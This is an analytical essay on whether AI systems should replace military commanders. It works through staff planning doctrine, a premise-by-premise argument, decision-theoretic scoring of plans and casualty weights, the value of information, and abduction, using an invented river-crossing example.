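# Could Better Battlefield Decisions Justify Replacing Military Commanders with AI?

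## What commanders do, and the argument for replacing them

A military commander is an officer who has lawful authority over a force and a duty to answer for what the force does. The commander works with a staff of officers who gather information, prepare plans and turn the commander's decisions into orders. Armed forces now use AI software for parts of this staff work, and some writers argue that AI should also make the commander's decisions. They argue that an AI system can take in more information than a headquarters can, faster and more accurately, and would therefore find out what the headquarters does not know and choose better plans.

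The argument is about command, which means choosing objectives, plans and risks for a whole force. It is separate from the better-known dispute over autonomous weapons, such as a single drone or missile that selects its own target.

### From a report to an order

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision. According to an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, armies divide the work among sections, each of which follows part of the situation and keeps a "running estimate", a judgment it updates as reports come in.

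An invented example shows how the work is divided. On a Tuesday evening, a drone crew reports enemy vehicles leaving a town that has the only road bridge for forty kilometres. Two hours later, the division headquarters orders one of its brigades, about four thousand soldiers, to seize a river crossing by dawn on Thursday so that the rest of the division can cross.

The U.S. Army's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, lists receipt of the mission as the first step and mission analysis as the second. The brigade's staff works out which tasks the order implies, what troops, fuel and bridging equipment the brigade has, and what the order rules out. Meanwhile, the intelligence officers study the ground and the enemy. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes this work as four stages that end in a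 forecast of the enemy's plans. The brigade's plan depends heavily on that forecast, so errors in the forecast carry over into the plan.

Mission analysis also identifies what the commander doesn't yet know, such as whether the bridge will carry a seventy-tonne tank, whether the enemy has wired it with explosives, and where the armoured battalion that a patrol last saw on Sunday is now. Each of these is an information requirement, a fact the commander needs for a particular decision but does not yet have. The brigade has far more unknowns than drones and patrols to investigate them, so the commander has to rank them and send patrols only to answer questions that could change the plan.

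Next the staff writes courses of action, which are possible plans for which units do what, where, when and with what support. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires that they differ from one another and that each cover all the tasks. Here, either one battalion could rush the bridge on Wednesday night, or the brigade could build a pontoon crossing twelve kilometres downstream under cover of artillery. Staff officers war-game both plans. One officer plays the enemy, the others move the brigade's units step by step, and they all note where each plan fails and what the brigade would do then.

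The staff scores the plans on the commander's criteria: time, expected losses, harm to the townspeople, and the chance of complete failure. The pontoon crossing scores best on everything except time, and the staff recommends it. The commander chooses the bridge because she judges that the enemy's withdrawal has opened a gap that will close by Thursday. She accepts the risk of explosives and sends engineers with the leading company to deal with them.

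The staff then drafts the order in the Army's five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal). The commander herself writes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state she wants. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), quotes Field Marshal William Slim, who recalled that this was the only part of his wartime orders he drafted himself. The intent guides subordinates when the plan fails. If the leading company finds the bridge destroyed, its captain can work out that any nearby crossing still serves the purpose, and he need not wait for a new order.

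### The art of command and the science of control

U.S. Army doctrine separates control from command, though the two run together in the brigade's case. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. The manual describes it as "more science than art" because it rests on things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons. How long a tank battalion needs to drive forty kilometres in the dark is a question of control. Command is "more art than science" because it involves intangibles that call for judgment. A commander must decide, for example, whether gaining a few hours is worth the chance of losing the leading company.

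Earlier doctrine defined the terms "art of command" and "science of control". The 2019 edition dropped the definitions but kept the contrast, with the caveat that control also requires some art, because someone must judge how tired a unit is and how much will go wrong while it travels.

In this doctrine, command also belongs to an individual, never to an organisation or a headquarters. Law and regulation give that individual the power to enforce orders, and she may delegate authority to subordinates but remains responsible for what they do with it. So when the brigade commander picks the bridge, she both judges which plan is best and exercises a legal power for which she will answer. Anyone who argues for replacing her because an AI has better judgment must also show why the AI should hold that power.

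The same manual says that machines or calculations cannot precisely control war. This claim states doctrine and is not evidence of what software can do. The Army published it in 2019, so it predates the language models that several current planning systems use.

### How commanders decide

In *What Military Commanders do and how they do it*, Sjøgren (2022) draws on 30 interviews with former and current NATO commanders and senior staff officers, and concludes that commanders make the key decisions in planning by professional judgment rather than from the comparison table alone. They find structured procedures useful but limited, since a plan may need surprise, creativity or a risk that following the procedure would discourage. Sjøgren argues that a staff left to itself drifts into mechanical behaviour and follows a bureaucratic logic of control and optimisation. Part of the commander's job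 is to keep the force from choosing a predictable textbook plan, which can score well on every criterion and still be the one the enemy has prepared for.

*War, PowerPoint, and hypnotised chickens*, a study of staff work in a military headquarters, adds that staff routines carry an unspoken belief that war is a managerial problem with an optimal solution. The argument for replacing commanders holds only if some version of that belief is true.

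Much professional judgment is intuition. *The 7-Step Model*, an Army study, compared a seven-step planning method with recognition-primed decision making, in which an experienced officer recognises a familiar kind of situation and takes the first response that looks workable, without weighing alternatives. The study recommended that the Army keep teaching the seven steps to junior leaders and also adopt a planning method based on recognition. Which method fits depends on the officer's experience and how familiar the situation is.

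The shortcut that makes intuition fast also makes its errors predictable. People tend to stay too close to their first estimate (anchoring) and look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). A commander who wants the bridge will tend to read the departing vehicles as a retreat, though they could be bait. Lack of sleep, which is common in headquarters during combat, makes these errors worse. It is much harder to establish how often they change the outcome of a battle, because interviews like Sjøgren's record how officers understand their own work, not whether their judgments were good.

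### Four degrees of handing over

"Using AI in command" covers very different arrangements. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

| Degree | What the system does | What the human does | In the brigade's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Collects, sorts and displays facts | Makes the plans and chooses among them | A map shows where the armoured battalion is now |
| Recommendation | Proposes or ranks courses of action | Weighs them and decides | The software ranks the pontoon crossing above the bridge |
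| Acceptance by default | Puts forward a proposal that goes ahead unless someone objects | Can object, but normally lets it through | The order goes out in ten minutes unless the commander stops it |
| Replacement | Makes a choice that becomes the order | Takes no decision in between | The software orders the crossing and the units move |

The degrees apply to single decisions, so one program can fall under several of them in a day. The staff may argue over its ranking at noon and approve another unread at three in the morning. When the commander has no real basis, time or freedom to depart from the recommendation, the arrangement is de facto replacement, whatever it is officially called.

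The level of command also matters. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an opinion piece published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, proposes organising AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) as subordinates to human commanders, who would set the intent and own the risk. The agents would act within that intent even when they could not reach the commander. On the scale above, this counts as replacement for the small decisions the agents make, though a human still commands them.

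According to their owners, the systems in use or on trial in 2026 are at the first two degrees. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support software to the 1970s. Such software can help build a picture of the situation, and it can generate and rank courses of action.

Palantir's Maven Smart System has begun to move from the first task on this list, providing information, to the second, making recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes an information tool, a digital map display that every US regional command already uses, and reports a memo from the deputy defence secretary giving the system stable, long-term funding. Park and colleagues, relying on earlier reports, add that the US military integrated Anthropic's language model Claude into Maven, where it helped to analyse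 intelligence and to rank potential targets by priority, which is already a form of recommendation.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is meant from the outset to make recommendations. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network will shorten the time needed to turn intelligence into "informed options for commanders". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will recommend courses of action while humans keep supervisory roles. Defense One (2026) quotes the department as saying that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". All three accounts are based on what the department itself announced.

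COA-GPT is further from field use. The Army Research Laboratory built it as an experimental testbed for generating and comparing courses of action, and took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. In a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Army speaks of cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds, and quotes the program manager as saying, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI." But the laboratory intends to study how such software shifts the traditional duties of planning staffs.

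Army Cyber Command uses AI agents outside battle planning. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that his headquarters watches the agents work and decides which tasks they may do alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that, for now, a human checks everything.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Park and colleagues found that, because of security rules and commercial secrecy, few technical details are public and few evaluations of systems that automate planning from end to end have been published. Wood and colleagues had to infer the likely uses of the more secret systems from what was already known. Knowing how often officers reject the software's proposals, and how long they look at them first, would help show whether they treat them as recommendations or accept them by default. Press releases that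 call a system "decision support" don't provide this information. Militaries are already using such systems while these questions remain open. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how West Point cadets and the general public respond to AI advice, notes that the United States has used them in its war against Iran to get information to commanders faster.

### The argument, premise by premise

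None of these institutions proposes to replace commanders, but the argument for doing so draws on their claims. According to War on the Rocks, the Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of analysis. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, complain that American planning has not fundamentally changed since Napoleon, and promise agents that plan and act "at speeds no human staff can match". They write for Scale AI, which sells such systems, so this is a sales claim and needs outside evidence. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the goal as "human decisions at machine speed".

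That goal invites an obvious question. If the software needs seconds and the commander needs an hour, why wait for the commander? The War on the Rocks article on staffs would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and answers for it. The argument for replacement does not stop there. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Some battlefield decisions are objectively better than others.
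2. AI systems are better than commanders and staffs at finding the information that a headquarters lacks.
3. AI systems choose better courses of action.
4. This superiority holds in war.
5. The superiority is lost if a human keeps the decision.
6. Whoever decides better should decide.

Therefore AI systems should replace commanders.

The conclusion needs all six premises, and each can fail separately. If nothing ranks a plan that saves six hours against one that spares forty soldiers, premise 1 fails for that choice, because "better" has no meaning there. Either of premises 2 and 3 can hold without the other. A system might choose superbly between the bridge and the pontoons on the facts it has but never raise the question of explosives, or it might locate the missing battalion and then pick the wrong plan. Some trials have favoured the software by a wide margin. Those results could be accurate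 and still not carry over to an enemy who jams, hides and lies, and premise 4 would then fail.

The argument needs premise 5 to justify replacing commanders rather than advising them. If a commander can keep nearly all of the gain by studying the software's proposal for five minutes, the first four premises support giving her the software and leaving her in command. Unlike the claims about performance, premise 6 concerns who ought to hold authority. A patient can agree that the surgeon judges better and still keep the right to refuse the operation. Similarly, someone can accept every claim about the machine's skill and still deny that skill is what entitles anyone to command.

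## What makes one battlefield decision objectively better than another

The argument's first premise is that some battlefield decisions are objectively better than others. "Better" can mean at least three things: the decision turns out best, the available evidence best supports it, or the commander reached it by a sounder procedure. A decision can easily meet one of these standards and fail the others. The brigade commander who chose the bridge, for example, might capture it without losing a soldier, even though the evidence favoured the pontoon crossing and she overruled her staff's comparison of the options.

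Moral philosophers usually call an act "objectively right" if it is best given the facts, and "subjectively right" if it is best given what the agent believes. The essay *Subjective Rightness* describes both terms as widely accepted. In a standard example, a flood threatens ten miners who are all in one of two shafts, but the rescuers don't know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides and only one miner dies. With even odds, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers should block neither. Yet they know that blocking one of the shafts would turn out better. Muñoz and Spencer write in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that the agent in such a case subjectively ought to do something the agent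 knows is objectively wrong. A commander who holds her reserve between two roads because she can't tell which one the enemy will use reasons in the same way.

### Why results alone cannot grade a decision

Suppose one commander sends a battalion through an unchecked minefield at night, ignoring a safe road nearby. Her engineers give the battalion a 10% chance of getting through, and it does. Another commander checks every assumption she has time to check and picks a plan with a 90% chance of success, but it fails. Although the first commander got the better result, hardly anyone would want her to lead the next operation, because her decision was worse given what she knew at the time.

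People find it hard to keep this distinction in mind once they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one pair of cases, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave his decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though he had the same information in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. These judgments were about surgery, but comparing commanders with machines on the basis of remembered victories would risk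 the same mistake.

Baron and Hershey accept results as evidence of a decision's quality when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision maker knew, or when there is a series of similar decisions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of victory at 70% and loses. That one battle can't show whether his estimate was wrong or he was unlucky. If generals' estimates are accurate, they should win about 70% of the battles they rate at 70%. This is hard to check because important events in war are rare, officials seldom state probabilities, and the most important estimates are often classified. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, points out that even afterwards nobody can know which of two plans was better, because the commander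 never carried out the one he rejected.

A long record of success can also be misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* compares a lottery that has a 60% chance of paying $10 with one that has a 20% chance of paying $100. The second succeeds a third as often but is worth more than three times as much on average ($20 against $6). A commander who attempts only easy objectives can succeed often and achieve little, and a machine's win rate can be misleading for the same reason.

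A sound procedure does not guarantee a good decision either. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973 against the advice of most of his advisers, on the intuition that capturing a small piece of territory would make negotiations possible. Critics call this reckless, while admirers credit his willingness to ignore sensible advice. Friedman and Zeckhauser also cite an experiment in which a well-known technique for intelligence analysis, weighing competing hypotheses, may have made estimates slightly less accurate. A machine that reads more reports and compares more plans than a staff has a better procedure in an obvious way, but someone still has to show that the procedure produces better decisions.

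The argument for replacing commanders therefore has to rely on evidence about which plan had the best prospects, given what the headquarters knew or could have found out in time.

### What data can and cannot settle

Decision theorists answer that question by giving each plan a score for its expected value. A simple version is:

U = V × p(success) − a × own deaths − c × civilian deaths

V is the value of success, p(success) is the probability of success, and the deaths are the average numbers expected if the plan goes ahead. The weights a and c set how much each death counts. Setting a = 1 makes the death of one of the brigade's own soldiers the unit of measurement. If V = 200, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth two soldiers' lives.

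Suppose the brigade's staff has these two plans:

| | Chance of success | Own deaths | Civilian deaths | Score (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 20 | 30 | 180 − 20 − 30c = 160 − 30c |
| Plan B | 80% | 25 | 5 | 160 − 25 − 5c = 135 − 5c |

Subtracting the second score from the first gives 25 − 25c, so Plan A is better if c is below 1, Plan B is better if c is above 1, and the two tie if c is exactly 1. Someone who counts every death equally will set c to 1. Someone who thinks soldiers have accepted a danger that civilians have not will set c higher and choose Plan B. Someone who thinks a commander owes more to her own troops will set it lower and choose Plan A.

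Better sensors and larger databases can improve the estimates in the first three columns, but they can't supply c. Friedman and Zeckhauser hold that there is no objective way to decide how much weight leaders should give to lives, money and other national interests. Even if c has a correct value, as a philosopher might argue, no amount of drone footage would reveal it. Data may help to show what the crossing would do for the division's campaign, but the value of success also depends on how much the campaign is worth, which is a political question. The law also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, whatever their score.

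The ranking still depends heavily on the estimates. With the same casualty figures and V = 200, it reverses when c equals 0.2 plus eight times the difference between the two plans' probabilities of success. If Plan A has a 90% chance and Plan B an 80% chance, the ranking reverses at c = 1. If Plan A's true chance is also 80%, it reverses at c = 0.2, and most people who preferred Plan A would have to change their minds.

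Errors of that size are common. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. The officials were answering quick survey questions, mostly about current facts, so this measures their intuitions rather than a staff's considered forecasts. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced their overconfidence. But a commander short of time relies on such intuitions, and a well-calibrated machine could help her then without making any value judgments.

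### Plans that are better on every count

Some comparisons don't require agreed weights. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. A Plan C with a 90% chance of success, 20 own deaths and 5 civilian deaths would dominate both plans in the table. Anyone who wants success and fewer deaths should prefer it, whatever they think about c. If the estimates are right, Plan C is objectively better in the sense on which the argument for replacement depends.

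It is less clear how often one military plan dominates another. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that errors that can be identified without value judgments or subjective probabilities are rare in international politics. They cite the Charge of the Light Brigade as an exception, because a badly written order sent cavalry against an impregnable position. But they argue from cases of high policy and don't count how often dominance occurs among military plans. It may be more common in routine work, where one supply route can be both shorter and safer than another.

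The more criteria there are for comparing two plans, the less likely one plan is to be better on all of them. Suppose that two plans are compared on four unrelated criteria, with no ties, and that each plan is equally likely to win on any of them. The chance that one of them wins on all four is 1 in 8. Real criteria often conflict, which lowers the chance further. For example, moving faster usually exposes troops to more danger.

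Advocates of AI can fairly reply that software can search thousands of plans for one that beats the staff's on every count. If staffs often miss such plans, machine search could save lives without anyone having to agree on what a life is worth. But once the search has removed every plan that another beats on every count, each remaining plan is better than each of the others in some way and worse in another. A better search therefore makes the final choice depend more on how much weight each count gets.

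People can also disagree about the weights and still choose the same plan. If Plan B had only a 30% chance of success, only someone who set the weight c above 5 would prefer it, so people who set c anywhere between 0.5 and 3 would all choose Plan A. When no plan dominates, a useful test of whether one is "objectively better" is therefore whether it ranks higher under every set of weights that the people with authority over the operation are prepared to defend.

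### Prediction and judgment

Software can rank options only against an aim, and somebody has to choose that aim. Simpson illustrates this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in 2016. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, regardless of how much territory it wins by, so it chooses a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one. Simpson calls this "a design decision" and notes that such a decision matters little in Go but could matter greatly in an open-ended, real situation.

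A planning system built on AlphaGo's principle would set both a and c to zero. It would choose Plan A no matter how many civilians died, and it would lose fifty more of the brigade's soldiers to gain one percentage point, all without any error in its arithmetic. Simpson also suspects that ignoring the margin helps to explain AlphaGo's surprising moves. The most famous, move 37 in the second game, shocked expert commentators at the time and was later seen as decisive. When a machine's plan surprises a staff, its forecasts may be better than theirs, but it may also be maximising something they would never have agreed to.

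Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, separate these two possibilities. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will go. Judgment means specifying the payoffs. In the formula above, the probability of success and the expected deaths are predictions, while V, a and c are judgments. They argue that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they conclude that relying on AI makes people more important in war. Their 2020 essay sorts military tasks as follows:

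| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Payoffs hard to define** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

This classification is an argument rather than a measurement, and it predates the language models now used in planning software. It still shows how much premise 2 could achieve by itself. If AI systems found the information that headquarters lack, command would move from the right-hand column to the left but stay in the bottom row.

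Prediction, unlike judgment, can be graded objectively. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain scores 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Since some things are harder to forecast than others, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose comparing decision makers with colleagues who had similar information. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, President Obama's advisers gave estimates between 40% and 95% that bin Laden was there. Obama called it fifty-fifty, which was lower than every estimate except that of a team whose job was to be sceptical. Bin Laden was there, so most of the advisers had forecast better than the president, though one case is weak evidence of skill. Their forecasts also don't show that they would make better decisions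 than Obama, whose choice to order the raid depended partly on how much killing bin Laden was worth and how much harm a crisis with Pakistan would do.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgment can be specified in advance where the conditions for each action can be defined precisely, so a human may not have to be present at every decision. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), three US Air Force officers, propose that machines list the options, the possible results and their probabilities, while commanders set the values. A commander might give 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier at no loss and sinking two carriers but losing two jets, since both come to 1,000 points. If she strongly prefers one, the points are wrong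 and she should change them. The software can then apply her values at machine speed.

A more ambitious reply is that a system could learn the weights from the choices commanders or political leaders make, without asking them to assign points. If a commander picks Plan B over Plan A, her c is apparently above 1. After enough such choices, the software could estimate c closely.

But choices reflect beliefs as well as values. If she privately thinks that Plan A has only an 80% chance, picking Plan B shows just that her c is above 0.2. The software would record her overconfidence about one plan as a moral opinion about civilians. Asking for her probabilities along with her choices would help, but other problems would remain. Commanders disagree with one another, and averaging their weights would produce a figure that none of them had endorsed. Political leaders may value a crossing differently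 on Thursday than on Tuesday because negotiations have begun. And a record of how officers have weighed civilian lives doesn't show how they ought to weigh them.

So the reply counters the claim that machines can never apply human values, but it weakens premise 1, because a plan chosen with learned weights is better by the standards of the people who supplied the weights. That may be all a military needs if those people have the authority to set the standards. This is a weaker claim than "objectively better", and it leaves a human responsible for the part of the decision that the data didn't settle.

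### Who carries the risk

The total number of expected deaths doesn't show who is likely to die. Suppose one plan spreads 20 expected deaths evenly across a brigade of 4,000, so each soldier has a 0.5% chance of being killed. Another concentrates all 18 of its expected deaths in one company of 100, where each soldier's chance is 18%. With everything else equal, the second plan scores two points better under the formula.

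Simpson argues that this kind of shift is almost inevitable when an AI system recommends a plan that human commanders would not choose. Even if the total risk falls, some soldiers will probably face more risk than they would under an ordinary plan. He imagines a system that sends a tank into a town where infantry would normally go, because it calculates that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be there. The tank may take a vital position quickly if the calculation is right, but if it is wrong, the crew are in the kind of place where tanks are most vulnerable. Simpson thinks the shift may be justified, but that the people it affects may not know about it.

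Human commanders also concentrate risk on a few people, as the brigade commander did when she sent engineers with the leading company to a bridge that might be wired with explosives. A designer could add a penalty for this to the formula, but someone would also have to judge how large the penalty should be.

### Whether machines are objective

A common argument for trusting machine decisions is that machines have no emotions, and it has some merit. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it has no reputation to protect. Simpson expects AI-produced intelligence to be less prone to confirmation bias and AI systems to be risk neutral, with neither the fear of death nor the taste for danger that can distort soldiers' choices.

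Risk neutrality, however, only makes sense relative to an aim. AlphaGo is risk-neutral about winning, so it prefers a 90% chance of a narrow win to an 89% chance of a large one. To someone who cared about territory, giving up that much expected territory for a slightly more certain win would look cautious. Removing emotion doesn't settle which of these attitudes a designer should build in.

DeWees and colleagues warn that algorithms can show overconfidence and other typical human biases when their training data contain them. Goldfarb and Lindsay make the same point about data skewed by race or gender. Both are general warnings rather than tests of military planners, but civilian systems have often worked less well for ethnic and linguistic minorities.

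The worked example shows how such a bias could change an order. Suppose a system learns to predict civilian deaths from a military's own records, which include only half of those deaths. It will predict 15 civilian deaths under Plan A and 2.5 under Plan B. The difference between the scores becomes 25 − 12.5c, and the ranking reverses at c = 2 instead of 1. A commander who sets c at 1.5 should get Plan B, but the software will recommend Plan A. The software applies her weights exactly as she gave them, but the effect is the same as halving the value she puts on civilian lives.

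Leaving an aim out of the formula has a more drastic effect, because it gives that aim a weight of zero. If the designers count deaths but not the loss of the only road bridge for forty kilometres, the system will treat destroying the bridge as harmless. A frightened or exhausted officer might also overlook the bridge, but she could notice it on the map and take it into account. A system with a fixed formula will leave it out every time until someone changes the formula.

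## Finding the information a commander lacks

According to premise 2, AI systems are better than commanders and staffs at finding the information that a headquarters lacks. Finding this information is a large part of a commander's work. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article about war games at the US Army War College, quotes the Duke of Wellington's remark that all the business of war is "to endeavour to find out what you don't know by what you do".

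The brigade at the river shows three of the ways a headquarters can lack information. The bridge's load rating is in a survey that another headquarters filed two years ago, so someone only has to find it. The staff know that they don't know whether the enemy has mined the bridge, and they can send a scout. Nobody has considered that last month's flood may have washed out the riverbed under one of the bridge's piers. A program could be excellent at retrieving the survey and directing the scout and still never raise the possibility of flood damage.

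### Searching files and combining reports

A keyword search finds only documents that contain the searcher's words. Many newer systems convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program converts an officer's question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. An officer who asks how much weight a bridge can carry can then find the engineers' survey even if it mentions only "axle limits". The program can search more text than any staff could read in the same time. But it will miss a survey that exists only on paper or on another network, and the language model may then write a confident-sounding answer from the next closest passage.

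*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, cites a Georgetown University report that the fire support staff of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but it doesn't show how often the smaller staff missed something the larger one would have caught.

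Software can also combine reports from different sensors, usually with some form of Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. Suppose the staff puts the chance of mines at 30%, so the odds are 3 to 7. A scout whose reports are right 80% of the time then reports mines. He is four times as likely to report mines when they are there (80%) as when they aren't (20%), so the odds become 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. If a second, equally reliable scout agrees, the odds rise to 48 to 7, or 87%.

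That last step assumes the scouts make their mistakes independently. If both are repeating what the same farmer told them, the second report adds nothing and the probability is still 63%. A program can do this arithmetic for thousands of reports, but only if it has a record of where each one came from. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of military decision software, lists missing information, misinformation and late reports as common features of military problems, and an enemy can cause all three on purpose.

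An estimate like the scout's 80% also needs evidence behind it. When a program identifies a tank in an image, Pfaff points out, a person can check the image, and over time those checks show how often the program is right. Nobody can check a forecast of the enemy's intentions this way before acting on it. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, therefore finds past reliability a reasonable guide when AI describes current conditions but a poorer one when it predicts enemy behaviour. A program may attach "80%" to both kinds of output even if its descriptions have been checked many times and its forecasts almost never.

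### What a fact is worth

Because the brigade has more questions than scouts, it needs a way to rank the questions. Decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the commander learns a given fact first:

Value of information = average score if she chooses after learning the fact − best average score if she chooses now

Suppose crossing the bridge is worth 100 if it is clear and −100 if it is mined, and using a slow but safe ford is worth 30. The chance of mines is again 30%.

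| What the commander learns first | What she does | Expected score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Crosses the bridge | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 | 0 |
| A report from a scout who is right 80% of the time | Crosses if he reports a clear bridge, otherwise uses the ford | 50 + 11.4 = 61.4 | 21.4 |
| The truth about the mines | Crosses if the bridge is clear, otherwise uses the ford | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 79 | 39 |

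In the scout's row, the bridge is clear and he reports it clear in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8). It is mined and he reports it clear in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). The commander crosses the bridge in both cases, which contributes 56 − 6 = 50 points. In the remaining 38% of cases, he reports mines and she uses the ford, which contributes 0.38 × 30 = 11.4 points.

Scouting takes time, and the delay reduces the 21.4-point gain. If each hour of waiting takes 5 points off, a scout who needs five hours causes a loss of 25 points and isn't worth sending. If better software gets the same report to the commander in two hours, the loss is only 10 points, leaving a gain of 11.4. In this example, faster reporting has measurable military value even though the report is no more accurate.

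Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. A scout who is right only 55% of the time is useless here, because the bridge still scores slightly higher than the ford after he reports mines. The commander may also think that either of two enemy companies is equally likely to hold the far bank, but if she would cross in the same way against both, she gains nothing by finding out which is there. Measured in bits, the standard unit of uncertainty, her uncertainty is 1 bit about the companies and only 0.88 about the mines. A program that sent its drones wherever uncertainty was greatest would therefore investigate the companies first.

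Ranking questions by value is the part of premise 2 that machines can best satisfy. A division may have hundreds of open questions and a few dozen drones, and each new report changes the value of the other answers. Software can recalculate the whole list every minute, which no staff could do by hand. People still have to supply the 100, the −100 and the 30, which are judgments rather than predictions.

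### When the question is not in the model

The calculation so far has left out the pier. Suppose there is a 25% chance, whether or not there are mines, that the flood has weakened the pier so much that the bridge would collapse under the tanks, which also scores −100. Crossing the bridge now succeeds only if there are no mines and the pier is sound, a chance of 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5%. The expected score is 52.5 − 47.5 = 5, compared with 30 for the ford, so the commander should use the ford. If an engineer inspected the pier first, she could cross the bridge when the pier was sound (an expected score of 40, given the risk of mines) and use the ford when it wasn't. Her expected score would then be 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 30 = 37.5, so the inspection is worth 7.5 points.

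In the staff's model, however, the inspection has zero value. The model does not include a pier, so the engineer's findings cannot change any option's score. The program would rank the inspection below any question with even slight value, recommend the bridge and predict a score of 40. Its arithmetic would be correct, and the screen would show no sign of a problem.

A human staff that hadn't thought of the pier would make the same mistake. Designers can guard against overconfidence by reserving some probability for "something we haven't considered", but this wouldn't lead anyone to look at the pier. An unexpected observation is more useful. If a drone photographs a sag in the bridge's deck, and nothing in the model makes a sag likely, the program can flag the photograph as an anomaly. Someone then has to think of what might have caused the sag.

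### The argument from abduction

Philosophers call this kind of thinking abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising fact to the explanation that best accounts for it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, traces its standard form to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. We observe something surprising, see that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The sagging deck is surprising, and an undermined pier would make it unsurprising, so the staff has reason to send an engineer.

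Neither deduction nor induction would lead an officer to think of the pier. She uses deduction if she reasons that this bridge carries seventy tonnes because all bridges of its type do. She uses induction if she reasons that the enemy has probably mined this bridge because they mined the last six.

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) use this difference to argue against AI command. They hold that war requires decisions based on abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that one form of logic can't substitute for the other. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command, even with more data or computing power. If they are right, premise 2 fails in the cases that matter most.

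There are good arguments for their view of war. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article published by the CIA, calls abduction the most common kind of inference in intelligence work. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) writes that intelligence officers use deduction when they study an enemy's doctrine and induction when they analyse its recent operations. He argues that neither can show when an enemy will do something unconventional, because both rely on the past. But many command decisions need little abduction. For example, a staff can work out when tanks will reach a river by using the distance and their usual speed.

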